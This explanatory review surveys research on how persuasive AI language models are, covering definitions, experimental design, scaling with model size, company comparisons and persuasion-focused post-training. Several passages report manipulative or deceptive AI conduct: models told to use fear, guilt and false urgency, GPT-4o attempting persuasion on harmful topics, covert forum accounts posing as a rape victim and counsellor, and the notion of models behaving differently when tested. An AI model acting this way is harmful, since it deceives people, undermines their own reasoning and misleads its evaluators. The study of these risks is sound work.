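# What makes AI systems persuasive: scale, training, voice and video, and situational awareness

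## What persuasive capability means and how it is measured

An AI system persuades people when it changes their beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. LLMs learn the patterns of language from enormous collections of text, and developers then train them further to hold a conversation. An LLM can argue for a tax, a charity, a vaccine or a scam, and it can argue with many people at once. Political scientists, psychologists, AI companies and government institutes have therefore run experiments to find out how much LLMs persuade the people who talk to them, and which properties of a model make it more persuasive.

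On 25 October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, according to the copy of the post on the University of Birmingham page *Super-persuasive AI*. He didn't specify a task, an audience or a human for comparison, and nobody can judge whether the forecast has come true without doing so. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems shifted opinions in text chats more than elite debaters did, including four world champions. In October, Linch (2026) took that result into account in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* and still placed AI persuasion somewhere between the median person and the median professional. The two conclusions are compatible because the experiments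 covered single conversations between strangers, whereas Linch also counts relationship-building, mass persuasion and capturing attention, and gives more weight to visible effects in the world than to laboratory results.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) takes the usual distinctions between kinds of influence from philosophy and adapts them to AI. Influence is the broadest term. Coercion is influence through irresistible incentives, such as a threat of violence, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does this by exploiting cognitive biases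 and mental short cuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, someone can play on a friend's guilt to get a favour without making the friend believe anything untrue.

Some writers use the word "persuasion" only for the rational kind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, contrasts persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, with manipulation, which deceives them. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer a wider sense that covers both, because a person or a model instructed to change someone's mind will probably use both. The wider sense also suits the experiments, because a ten-point shift on an opinion scale doesn't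 show whether reasons or deception caused it.

The two are hard to tell apart in a real conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Selective use of facts is a harder case, and Jones and Bergen mention that there may be no clear line there. Suppose a chatbot argues for a new runway with ten accurate figures about jobs and never mentions noise. Each sentence would pass as rational persuasion, but the listener would get a one-sided view of the runway.

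Lying ordinarily means saying something you disbelieve and intending the listener to believe it, but philosophers disagree about whether an LLM has beliefs or intentions in any useful sense. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by defining deception by its effect, a false belief in the listener. They reserve "strategic deception" for systems that produce falsehoods selectively, when rewards or instructions favour it. An experimenter can test for that by changing the incentive and checking whether the output changes. As Jones and Bergen acknowledge, their broader definition also counts a chatbot's innocent factual errors as deception.

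### Capability, propensity and impact

A model's persuasive capability is how well it can persuade or manipulate when it tries, and its propensity is how often it tries. Real-world impact depends on both, and on reach, meaning how many people a persuader gets to and how many of them engage.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the best evidence for distinguishing capability from propensity. It reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues. In another, they gave it only a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A second LLM searched the public-policy conversations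 for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was explicitly told to use them and in 8.8% when the model had only the hidden goal.

The first group of listeners did not move much further than the second, as they should have if manipulative cues did the persuading. On public policy, the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure. Explicit instructions made a detectable difference on one belief measure in finance, and in health they produced more reversals of opinion. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those whose conversations contained attacks on an out-group were more likely to. These last results are correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt because the listener is already resisting. Still,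 the number of manipulative replies is clearly a poor measure of persuasive success. Akbulut and colleagues argue that the number matters anyway, because an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. They call this process harm, as opposed to outcome harm.

Other tests measure only a model's propensity to attempt persuasion. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) has a model talk to a simulated listener on 600 topics, while a third model classifies each message as an attempt to persuade or not. On topics that nearly everyone would regard as harmful, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, made an attempt in 56–65% of opening messages with one simulated listener and 57–74% with another, depending on which model acted as judge. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the finding that GPT-4o often tries is solid. Because the listeners were simulated,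 the test doesn't show whether the attempts would have worked on real people.

A highly capable persuader has no impact without an audience, and Simon considers persuading people easy compared with getting their attention.

### The standard experiment

Most of what researchers know about capability comes from one experimental design, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used on the largest scale so far, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. After a short writing test and some questions about themselves, each participant received a random issue, rated three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained the rating in a text box. Participants were then randomly assigned to conditions. Most people in the treatment groups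 chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular stance. They could stop after two exchanges and had to stop after ten, and they averaged seven over about nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again, and the researchers explained the purpose of the study.

The persuasive effect is the average difference in final opinion between people who talked to the persuasive AI and a control group who did not. A control group is needed because ratings drift when people answer the same question twice, even if no one has argued with them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, such as party loyalty and mood, so a final difference too large to be chance must come from the conversation.

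In a hypothetical experiment, two thousand people rate the statement "City centres should be closed to private cars". Half then talk to an AI that argues for closure, and the other half talk to an AI about cooking.

| Group | People | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 1,000 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Neutral conversation | 1,000 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

The persuasive group rose by 9.3 points, but that figure is too generous, since the cooking group rose by 1.5 with no persuasion at all. Comparing the two groups at the end gives 56.3 − 47.5 = 8.8. This is still slightly too high, because by luck of the draw the persuasive group started one point ahead. If people who start a point higher tend to finish 0.8 points higher, the head start accounts for 0.8, and the effect is 8.0 percentage points (pp). In practice researchers do the whole calculation in one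 step, by fitting the equation

final rating = a + b × (1 for persuasive, 0 for neutral) + c × starting rating + error

to everyone's answers. The number b is the persuasive effect.

A different sample of two thousand people would have given a slightly different estimate, and the confidence interval shows how large that difference might be. Suppose individual ratings scatter around the equation's predictions with a standard deviation of 18 points. The standard error of the effect is then 18 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.8, and the 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 6.4 to 9.6 pp. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average effect. With only 100 people in each group, the interval would run from 3.0 to 13.0 pp, which would make a comparison of two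 models almost useless.

An interval that includes zero is consistent with both no effect and a real one. When Hackenburg and colleagues coached the elite debaters in their 2026 experiments, the debaters' effect rose by 1.0 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing or may have added two points.

The interval accounts only for chance. Dropout can also bias the comparison, for instance if the people who leave are those the AI annoyed. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a condition, at somewhat uneven rates across conditions. The researchers reran the analysis assuming that none of these participants had changed their minds, and reached the same conclusions. It is harder to rule out that participants guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. Hackenburg and colleagues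 could still detect some of the AI's effect five to ten months later, which is hard to explain as politeness. Most of the effect had gone by then, however, so politeness may still have inflated the first measurement.

The choice of control also affects the result. The 2026 experiments used a neutral chat, which removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues compared their model with a set of cards that already argued for the same side, which is a harder test than a neutral chat about a topic like cooking. A null result in their study therefore means that the model was no more persuasive than one-sided reading material. They found that the cards in the health study, which were made to look like reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive. This may partly explain why the AI looked weak there.

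The results are also easy to misread in two other ways. First, an average shift of 8 percentage points can mean that everyone moved 8 points or that one person in five moved 40, which could have very different effects on an election. Second, people confuse percentages with percentage points. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o beat a static message, a persuasive text that people read without being able to reply, by 2.94 percentage points. The same result is also reported as "41% more persuasive". Simon compares a ten-point shift to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

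### Cheaper tests and harder outcomes

Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, and AI companies have often wanted a persuasiveness score before each release. For several models, OpenAI based this score on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, a safety document from early 2025, describes the procedure. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, had its models reply to the same posts, and asked human evaluators to grade each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 grades, it computed the chance that a random AI reply would score above a random human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini scored between the 80th and 90th percentile. OpenAI considered performance above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman.

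That percentile is a rank among forum replies, as judged by evaluators who did not hold the opinions being challenged. Nobody measured whether the evaluators' own views changed. The rank also doesn't show how persuasive a reply is in absolute terms. If most replies on the forum persuade hardly anyone, a reply can rank above 90% of them and still change very few minds.

A comparison in Linch suggests that the test could also err in the other direction. OpenAI's evaluators placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile, but when researchers in Zurich covertly deployed it on the forum itself, its accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing real posters' minds. Linch takes this as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. That may be right, but the covert accounts also posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, so the gap partly reflects the effect of lying.

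For a time, OpenAI used these tests to grade persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, its internal procedure for dangerous capabilities. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated text persuasion a marginal "medium" after AI-written material beat professional human articles in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from that procedure and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

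Testing persuasion on simulated listeners costs even less. In a game from the same o3-mini document, one model plays a con artist and another, GPT-4o, plays a target who has just received $100. A version of o3-mini without safety training got a payment in 79% of conversations but only 9% of the available money, so it looks very persuasive by the first score and much less so by the second. Both scores measure GPT-4o's gullibility and don't show whether people would fall for the same lines.

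Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether LLMs are persuaded by the same replies as people. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had received a delta, which marks a reply that changed the poster's view. Eight LLMs played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view. They were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.079 and 0.178. Some models were persuaded too easily and others not easily enough, so a persuader's score would depend heavily on which model it faced. Averaging over many simulated listeners would not help much, because the models agreed with one another far more than with people. People responded to new material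 and confident language, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The human labels are also noisy (a poster may never have read the reply without a delta), which would lower agreement, but that noise does not explain why the models resemble each other. Jones and Bergen cite earlier work in which LLM judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with human ones, so simulation may serve for rough screening, but it is weak evidence about how much people would change their views.

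At the other extreme, researchers can measure what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models argue for eight real British petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 pp in one experiment and 19.7 pp in another. In the separate study with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pp, or about 21 pence. These effects should not be ranked against each other, because a percentage point is one point on the scale in an opinion experiment, one person in a hundred in the petition experiments and one penny in the donation study.

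In the petition study, the conditions that shifted attitudes most were not those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions, and 0.18 in a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies. These results make it unsafe to assume that whatever shifts opinion also gets people to act, and most experiments on AI persuasion have measured only opinion. They do not prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated, because a moderate correlation could easily go undetected with so few data points. The behavioural measures are also limited, since signing a petition and giving away pennies in a paid survey are small decisions, and larger ones may be much harder to influence.

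### What might make a model more persuasive

Researchers had reasons, some better than others, to expect that several properties would drive persuasive capability:

- Scale is the size of a model, in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or in the computation that goes into its pre-training. Many other abilities had grown predictably with scale, and persuasion might do the same.
- Post-training is the training after pre-training that shapes how a model behaves. It had already sharpened mathematics and reasoning, and developers can use it to reward a model directly for replies that convince people.
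- Volume of information might matter because a model has absorbed more facts and counterarguments than any one person, and can produce them in seconds.
- Knowledge of the listener seemed promising because advertisers and campaigns already tailor their messages to individuals. A model might go further with theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows, believes and wants.
- Voice and images add tone, faces and apparent evidence to the words, and people respond to all of these when other people use them.
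- Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether it is being tested. A model with this knowledge could fit its approach to the occasion, or behave differently in a test and so make the test misleading.

A simple way to organise the evidence is to write the persuasive effect as a sum:

effect ≈ starting value + scale + post-training + information + knowledge of the listener + voice and images + situational awareness

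The starting value is the effect of a reference model in a plain text chat. Each later term is the number of percentage points the effect gains or loses when one property changes and the others stay fixed. All terms have to refer to the same outcome and the same kind of control group.

The sum is a simplification that ignores interactions between its terms. If a larger model adds 2 pp and better post-training adds 3 pp, together they might add 5, or 4 because both improvements reach the same persuadable people, or 7 because only the larger model can make full use of the training. Such interactions do occur. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that one post-training method helped open models with only basic conversational training more than it helped commercial ones. The terms can also overlap. Post-training that teaches a model to cite more facts raises both the post-training term and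 the information term, so adding both counts the same gain twice.

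## Does a larger model persuade better?

Developers often release a model in several sizes, so researchers can compare a small persuader with a large one while holding much else constant. On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger, or falls and then recovers. Persuasiveness is especially hard to forecast because it depends on how real people respond, so researchers have to test each model experimentally.

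### Static messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults. Twenty-two were open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, were among the strongest commercial models when the experiment ran in spring 2024. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring Medicaid recipients to work, for a total of 720 messages. The researchers randomly assigned about 75% of participants to read one AI message, 5% to read a human-written one and 20% to read nothing, then asked everyone to rate their support for the position from 0 to 100.

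An open-weight model that has only been pre-trained can continue text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. The researchers therefore trained all 22 models on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, so that they wouldn't mistake the effects of different post-training for the effects of size.

A model of average size for the sample, 37.9 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.77 percentage points. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a further gain of about 2.9 points, based on an estimated 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87).

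Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same amount. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 pp, and so does going from 10 billion to 100 billion. But the second step takes 90 billion extra parameters rather than 9 billion, so each extra parameter adds a tenth as much on average. Plotted against parameter count on a linear scale, the curve rises steeply among small models and then looks almost flat.

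Neither of the commercial models, the largest in the study, was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. No model significantly beat the human-written messages. Comparing two models is much less precise than fitting a slope through all 24, so the study could easily have missed gaps of a point or two. The commercial models' true sizes are unknown. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for each, but unconfirmed reports put them near 1.7 trillion. If those reports are right, the returns to size diminish even faster.

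The researchers had committed to the logarithmic curve before collecting data. Afterwards they tried four other shapes, and the best fit was a log-logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. If that curve holds for larger models, a model with 3 trillion parameters would write messages less than 1 pp more persuasive than those of a 300-billion-parameter model, and a model with 30 trillion would gain 1.25 pp over the same baseline. A power law, which has no ceiling, implies a gain of perhaps 5 pp from 300 billion to 30 trillion, a large difference for anyone worried about elections. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.51 for the power law. Another measure of fit showed a clearer difference. The evidence favours a ceiling, but the forecast depends on which curve is right, and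 the two are very similar over the model sizes tested so far.

### Coherence as an explanation

To find out what the larger models did better, Hackenburg and colleagues tested which features of the messages predicted how persuasive a model was. The only significant predictor was a basic task-completion score, which gave a message one point each for being in legible English, staying on the assigned topic and arguing the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4's scores matched theirs 96% of the time, and it then scored the full set. Message length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and moral and emotional language were not significant predictors.

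Models with an average task-completion score of 2 or lower had an estimated persuasive effect of zero, and effects rose sharply between scores of 2.5 and 3. When the researchers adjusted for this score, in effect comparing models that completed the task equally well, the advantage of larger models shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

Suppose, for example, that every message that stays on topic and argues the right side moves readers by 8 points, and that other messages have no effect. A small model that gets three messages in four right averages 6 points. A large model that gets them all right averages 8, although its good messages are no better than the small model's. An even larger model would also average 8, because it can't improve on a perfect record. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had the maximum score.

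If this account is correct, size mattered because it made models coherent, and further increases should matter much less. The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence for the slope. The researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and coherence was not randomly assigned to models, so the score may be a proxy for some other quality that also grows with size. A three-point checklist also can't distinguish a competent argument from a brilliant one.

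The study could also have understated the value of size if the developers of the two commercial models, the largest in the sample, had trained them to be less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this unlikely because both models wrote every message they were asked for, and because such training would probably damage related skills like creative writing. The participants leaned liberal, Democratic and female, but that would most likely have raised or lowered all the effects together and left the slope much the same.

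### Conversations

A 200-word message may be too short to reveal a larger model's advantage. In a conversation, the model has to follow and answer a stranger's objections over several turns. This gives it more chances to fail, so size can help more.

In their 2025 conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models before any training for persuasion. They measured scale by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training. For the open models, their figures equal six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with fewer parameters can therefore use more compute, as Llama3-8B did. It used more than twice the compute of Qwen1.5-14B because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen1.5-14B on 4 trillion. The largest model in the study, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 64,000 times as much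 compute as the smallest.

The researchers estimated each model's persuasive effect against the control group, then fitted a straight line relating those effects to the logarithm of compute. They also tried a curve that could bend if returns were levelling off, but it did not predict the results of models left out of the fit significantly better than the line did. The slope of the line depended on which models they included.

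| Models in the comparison | Post-training | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Mixed | +1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models | The same for every model | +1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own versions | Different and mostly secret | +0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row is the best evidence that size itself matters. The researchers post-trained each open model on the same 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation, so better post-training can't explain why the larger ones did better.

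The last row is much harder to interpret because developers' models can differ in both pre-training and post-training, and both affect persuasiveness. In a hypothetical case, tenfold compute adds 1.6 points, and two companies start from the same baseline of 6. The first company builds the smaller model, and its post-training adds 4 points, for a total of 10. The second uses ten times the compute, but its post-training adds only 1 point, for a total of 8.6. A line through these two models would fall by 1.4 points per tenfold increase in compute, even though the extra compute added 1.6 points. If the second company had used the better post-training and the first the worse, the totals would have been 11.6 and 7, and the line would have risen by 4.6 points. With many models, such errors would cancel if post-training quality were unrelated to model size. The study had only a handful of developers'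 models, and the two may have been related.

The individual results fit this explanation. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 had an effect of 11.76 pp, while an older version, presumably the same size, had an effect of 8.62 pp. GPT-4.5, with an estimated five and a half times the compute of GPT-4o, had an effect of 10.51 pp, and Grok-3, with about twelve times the compute of GPT-4o, had an effect of 9.05 pp.

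Size may also matter less among the largest models, as the log-logistic curve for static messages suggests. The open models can't rule this out, because the largest of them, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, used about as much compute as GPT-4o and a twelfth as much as Grok-3. The evidence with constant post-training therefore stops roughly where the leading models of 2025 began. The developers' slope was lower than the open models' by 1.39 pp, with an interval from −2.72 to −0.11. That is just enough to suggest that the difference isn't chance, but it doesn't show whether post-training or diminishing returns caused it. The interval for the developers' slope is also wide enough to include no benefit from size and, barely, the full 1.83 pp. The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, which adds another source of error.

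The two studies agree fairly well on the effect of scale if we assume that developers increase parameters and training text in the same proportion. The gain for static messages was 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, while the gain for conversations was 1.59 or 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute. Under that assumption, a model trained with ten times the compute has only about 3.2 times the parameters, and the static-message slope then predicts a gain of about 1.45 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation could gain more from scale than static messages do. The slopes provide little support for this, but the shapes of the curves provide some, since the conversation results showed no clear sign of levelling off within the range of the experiment.

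### What more compute would buy

The straight line for conversations can be written as

effect = a + b × log10(compute)

Here b is the gain in percentage points from a tenfold increase in compute, and a sets the height of the line. The base-10 logarithm counts tenfold steps, so it rises by 1 when compute grows ten times and by 2 when it grows a hundred times. If a new model uses k times the compute of an old one, subtracting one equation from the other removes a and leaves

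extra effect = b × log10(k), or k = 10^(extra effect ÷ b)

With b = 1.59, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 percentage points, so doubling the compute adds about half a point. Gaining one point takes 10^(1 ÷ 1.59), or about 4.3 times the compute, and gaining five points takes 10^(5 ÷ 1.59), or about 1,400 times.

These multiples are very sensitive to b because it is in the exponent. Five more points would take about 220 times the compute at the upper end of b's interval (2.13) and about 47,000 times at the lower end (1.07), so the figure of 1,400 should be quoted with that range.

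Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most capable models available in early 2025 had a persuasive effect of 10.6 pp. Their line predicts about 12.2 pp for a model with ten times the compute and 13.8 pp for one with a hundred times. Other changes bring similar gains with far less compute. For example, GPT-4o was 2.94 pp more persuasive in conversation than when it wrote a static message, and on this line a gain of that size would take about seventy times the compute.

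The formula also becomes less reliable the further it is extended beyond the data. It predicts gains without limit, but somebody who starts at 70 on a 100-point scale can move up by at most 30 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories that people's psychology sets a hard limit much sooner. If such a limit exists, the gains must eventually slow, and the models tested so far may not have reached that point. It is also uncertain how long developers can keep multiplying compute. At the central estimate, persuading people by five more points than Grok-3 would take around 6.5 × 10^29 operations.

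Researchers also can't assign sizes to models at random. The studies assigned participants to models at random, so they estimate each model's effect fairly, but the models differ in training data, design and age as well as size. In the conversation study, most of the smaller open models came from Alibaba and the largest came from Meta. The static-message researchers adjusted for model family and still found that size mattered, which is reassuring, but the slope is still a correlation across a small set of products. It also leaves out any compute that developers spend after pre-training, so a company could make a model much more persuasive in post-training without changing its position on the horizontal axis.

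### Newer models

Several studies have since tested newer models than those in these scaling curves. They compare products from different companies and don't estimate how persuasiveness changes with model size, so they address the slightly different question of whether persuasiveness depends on which company's model is used.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Control participants watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page. The researchers measured agreement on a five-point scale and then collapsed it into two categories, so the effects are changes in the percentage of people who took the side the chatbot argued for.

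In the first experiment, in August 2025, conversations about tuition raised that percentage by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person made the case. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking the result for a similar advertisement in an earlier experiment and reweighting it to match their new participants. The tuition comparison is therefore stronger evidence, but participants spent longer with the chatbot than with the video (the median conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the AI), so it compares two ways of campaigning and doesn't isolate the quality of the arguments.

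The ranking of the companies was fairly steady. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both topics, with 22.4 and 15.9 points, and Grok 4 was at or near the bottom, with 18.8 and 12.7. In the second experiment, in November 2025, newer models argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again had the largest overall effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. These averages are imprecise because effects varied widely with the topic and the side. The minimum-wage results are more precise, with standard errors of 1.4 points. On that topic, Claude beat Grok by 6.0 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 could well be chance. Refusals don't explain the gaps, since the models followed instructions in nearly every conversation.

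The ranking was much less stable when the prompt changed. Half of the chatbots were simply told to persuade. The other half were told to persuade with facts and evidence, using an instruction copied from the 2025 conversation experiments, where it had worked best.

| Model (second experiment) | Effect with plain prompt | Effect with information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
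| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model under one prompt and the least persuasive under the other. The exact order is doubtful because the standard errors run from 2.3 to 5.4 points, but GPT-4.1 had the same weakness in the first experiment, where the information prompt reduced its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A claim that one company's model is the most persuasive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

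Chen and colleagues also looked for differences in style by having an LLM rate 4,790 conversations on ten strategies and comparing the ratings with how much participants' views shifted. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, were associated with the largest shifts, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain prompt. Rebutting the participant was associated with smaller shifts, and citing sources and numbers had no detectable association. These are correlations, and the causation may run the other way, because a model might suggest a phone call once someone is already persuaded and keep rebutting someone who isn't.

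The researchers conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their results give only limited support for this. They did not test older models alongside the new ones, so part of the change since earlier studies may come from different participants and prompts. Grok 4 was also usually the weakest persuader they tested, even though they note that it scored 50.7% on a difficult exam of expert knowledge, about twice the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier. General ability may well help, but a high exam score is a poor guide to how persuasive a particular model will be.

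Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against elite debaters and other human persuaders. They describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer and chose it for the donation experiment for that reason. Two research teams in different countries have therefore found an Anthropic model to be the most persuasive. But both used text conversations about policy with paid survey participants, so neither result shows that the same models would lead in sales or health advice.

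*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no such ranking. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The overall difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favor, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families did not differ significantly from one another. For example, Claude 3 models scored 0.10 standard deviations below GPT-4 models, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.10.

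That null result is weak evidence that the families are equally persuasive. Each family contributed only three to five estimates, and all the GPT-3 estimates came from static messages while all the Claude estimates came from conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for format and topic, they found significant differences, but with GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4 and Claude behind both. They warn that a statistical model with so many factors and only 12 data points may be fitting noise. The adjustment is even less reliable because GPT-4 was the only family to appear in both formats, and its conversations were all about politics while its static messages were all about health. Their search also ended in May 2025, before most of the models that did well in later experiments were released.

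These studies measured different things, and any comparison has to allow for that. The meta-analysis compared AI with human persuaders, so a model could score poorly there because it faced good human writers. Chen and colleagues counted people who changed sides, which can produce much larger numbers than an average on an opinion scale. If two people in ten move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", support rises by 20 percentage points. On a scale from 0 to 100 with four steps of 25 points each, the same movement raises the average by only 5 points.

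Comparing two studies can mislead even when overlapping teams ran them and used the same scale. The frontier models of early 2025 had an effect of 10.6 pp, and the models in the 2026 contest averaged 13.9 pp. If model size explained the whole gain of 3.3 pp, it would imply about 120 times as much compute. But every AI in the 2026 attitude experiments used the information prompt, whereas the 2025 models were randomly assigned one of eight prompts, and in 2025 the information prompt alone beat the basic one by 2.29 pp. The 2026 experiments also covered only ten issues, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well, and compared the persuaders with a neutral chat. Any of these choices could account for part of the gain. Measuring how much came from the models would require an experiment that tests old and new models with the same prompts, issues and control group.

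## How post-training changes persuasiveness

In their 2025 conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two kinds of post-training meant to make a model more persuasive without changing its size.

### Copying good conversations and choosing good replies

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The researchers used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, adjusting the model's parameters to make it more likely to write what the persuader had written. They hoped it would learn what had made those conversations persuasive.

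A reward model scores candidate replies, here by how much each is expected to change the listener's mind. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to do this, using 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. At every turn of the experiment, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. A later experiment used 20 candidates, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Companies often use reward models to retrain a model, but here the persuading model's parameters didn't change, so the gain came entirely from selecting among its replies.

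A rough formula shows what selection depends on. Treat a conversation as a single choice among k candidates whose true persuasiveness follows a bell curve. Then

gain ≈ r × s × m(k)

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' persuasiveness, r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the truth, and m(k) is how far the best of k random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 12 candidates m is about 1.63, for 20 it is 1.87, and for 100 it is only 2.51. If candidates vary by 2 points and the scores correlate 0.5 with the truth, choosing from 12 adds about 1.6 points. Halving the variation halves the gain. Writing more candidates soon stops helping much, whereas a better judge or more varied candidates would help in direct proportion.

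### What the two methods added

Hackenburg and colleagues tried both methods on two open Llama models from Meta, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. They tested four versions of each model in a 2 × 2 design, using neither method, each one alone, or both.

| | No selection | Reward model selects each reply |
|---|---|---|
| General conversation training only | Base | Reward model |
| Also fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | Fine-tuning | Both |

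This design lets researchers use all four groups to estimate each method's effect. Comparing the right-hand column with the left gives the effect of the reward model, and comparing the bottom row with the top gives the effect of fine-tuning. The design also shows whether each method works better or worse when combined with the other.

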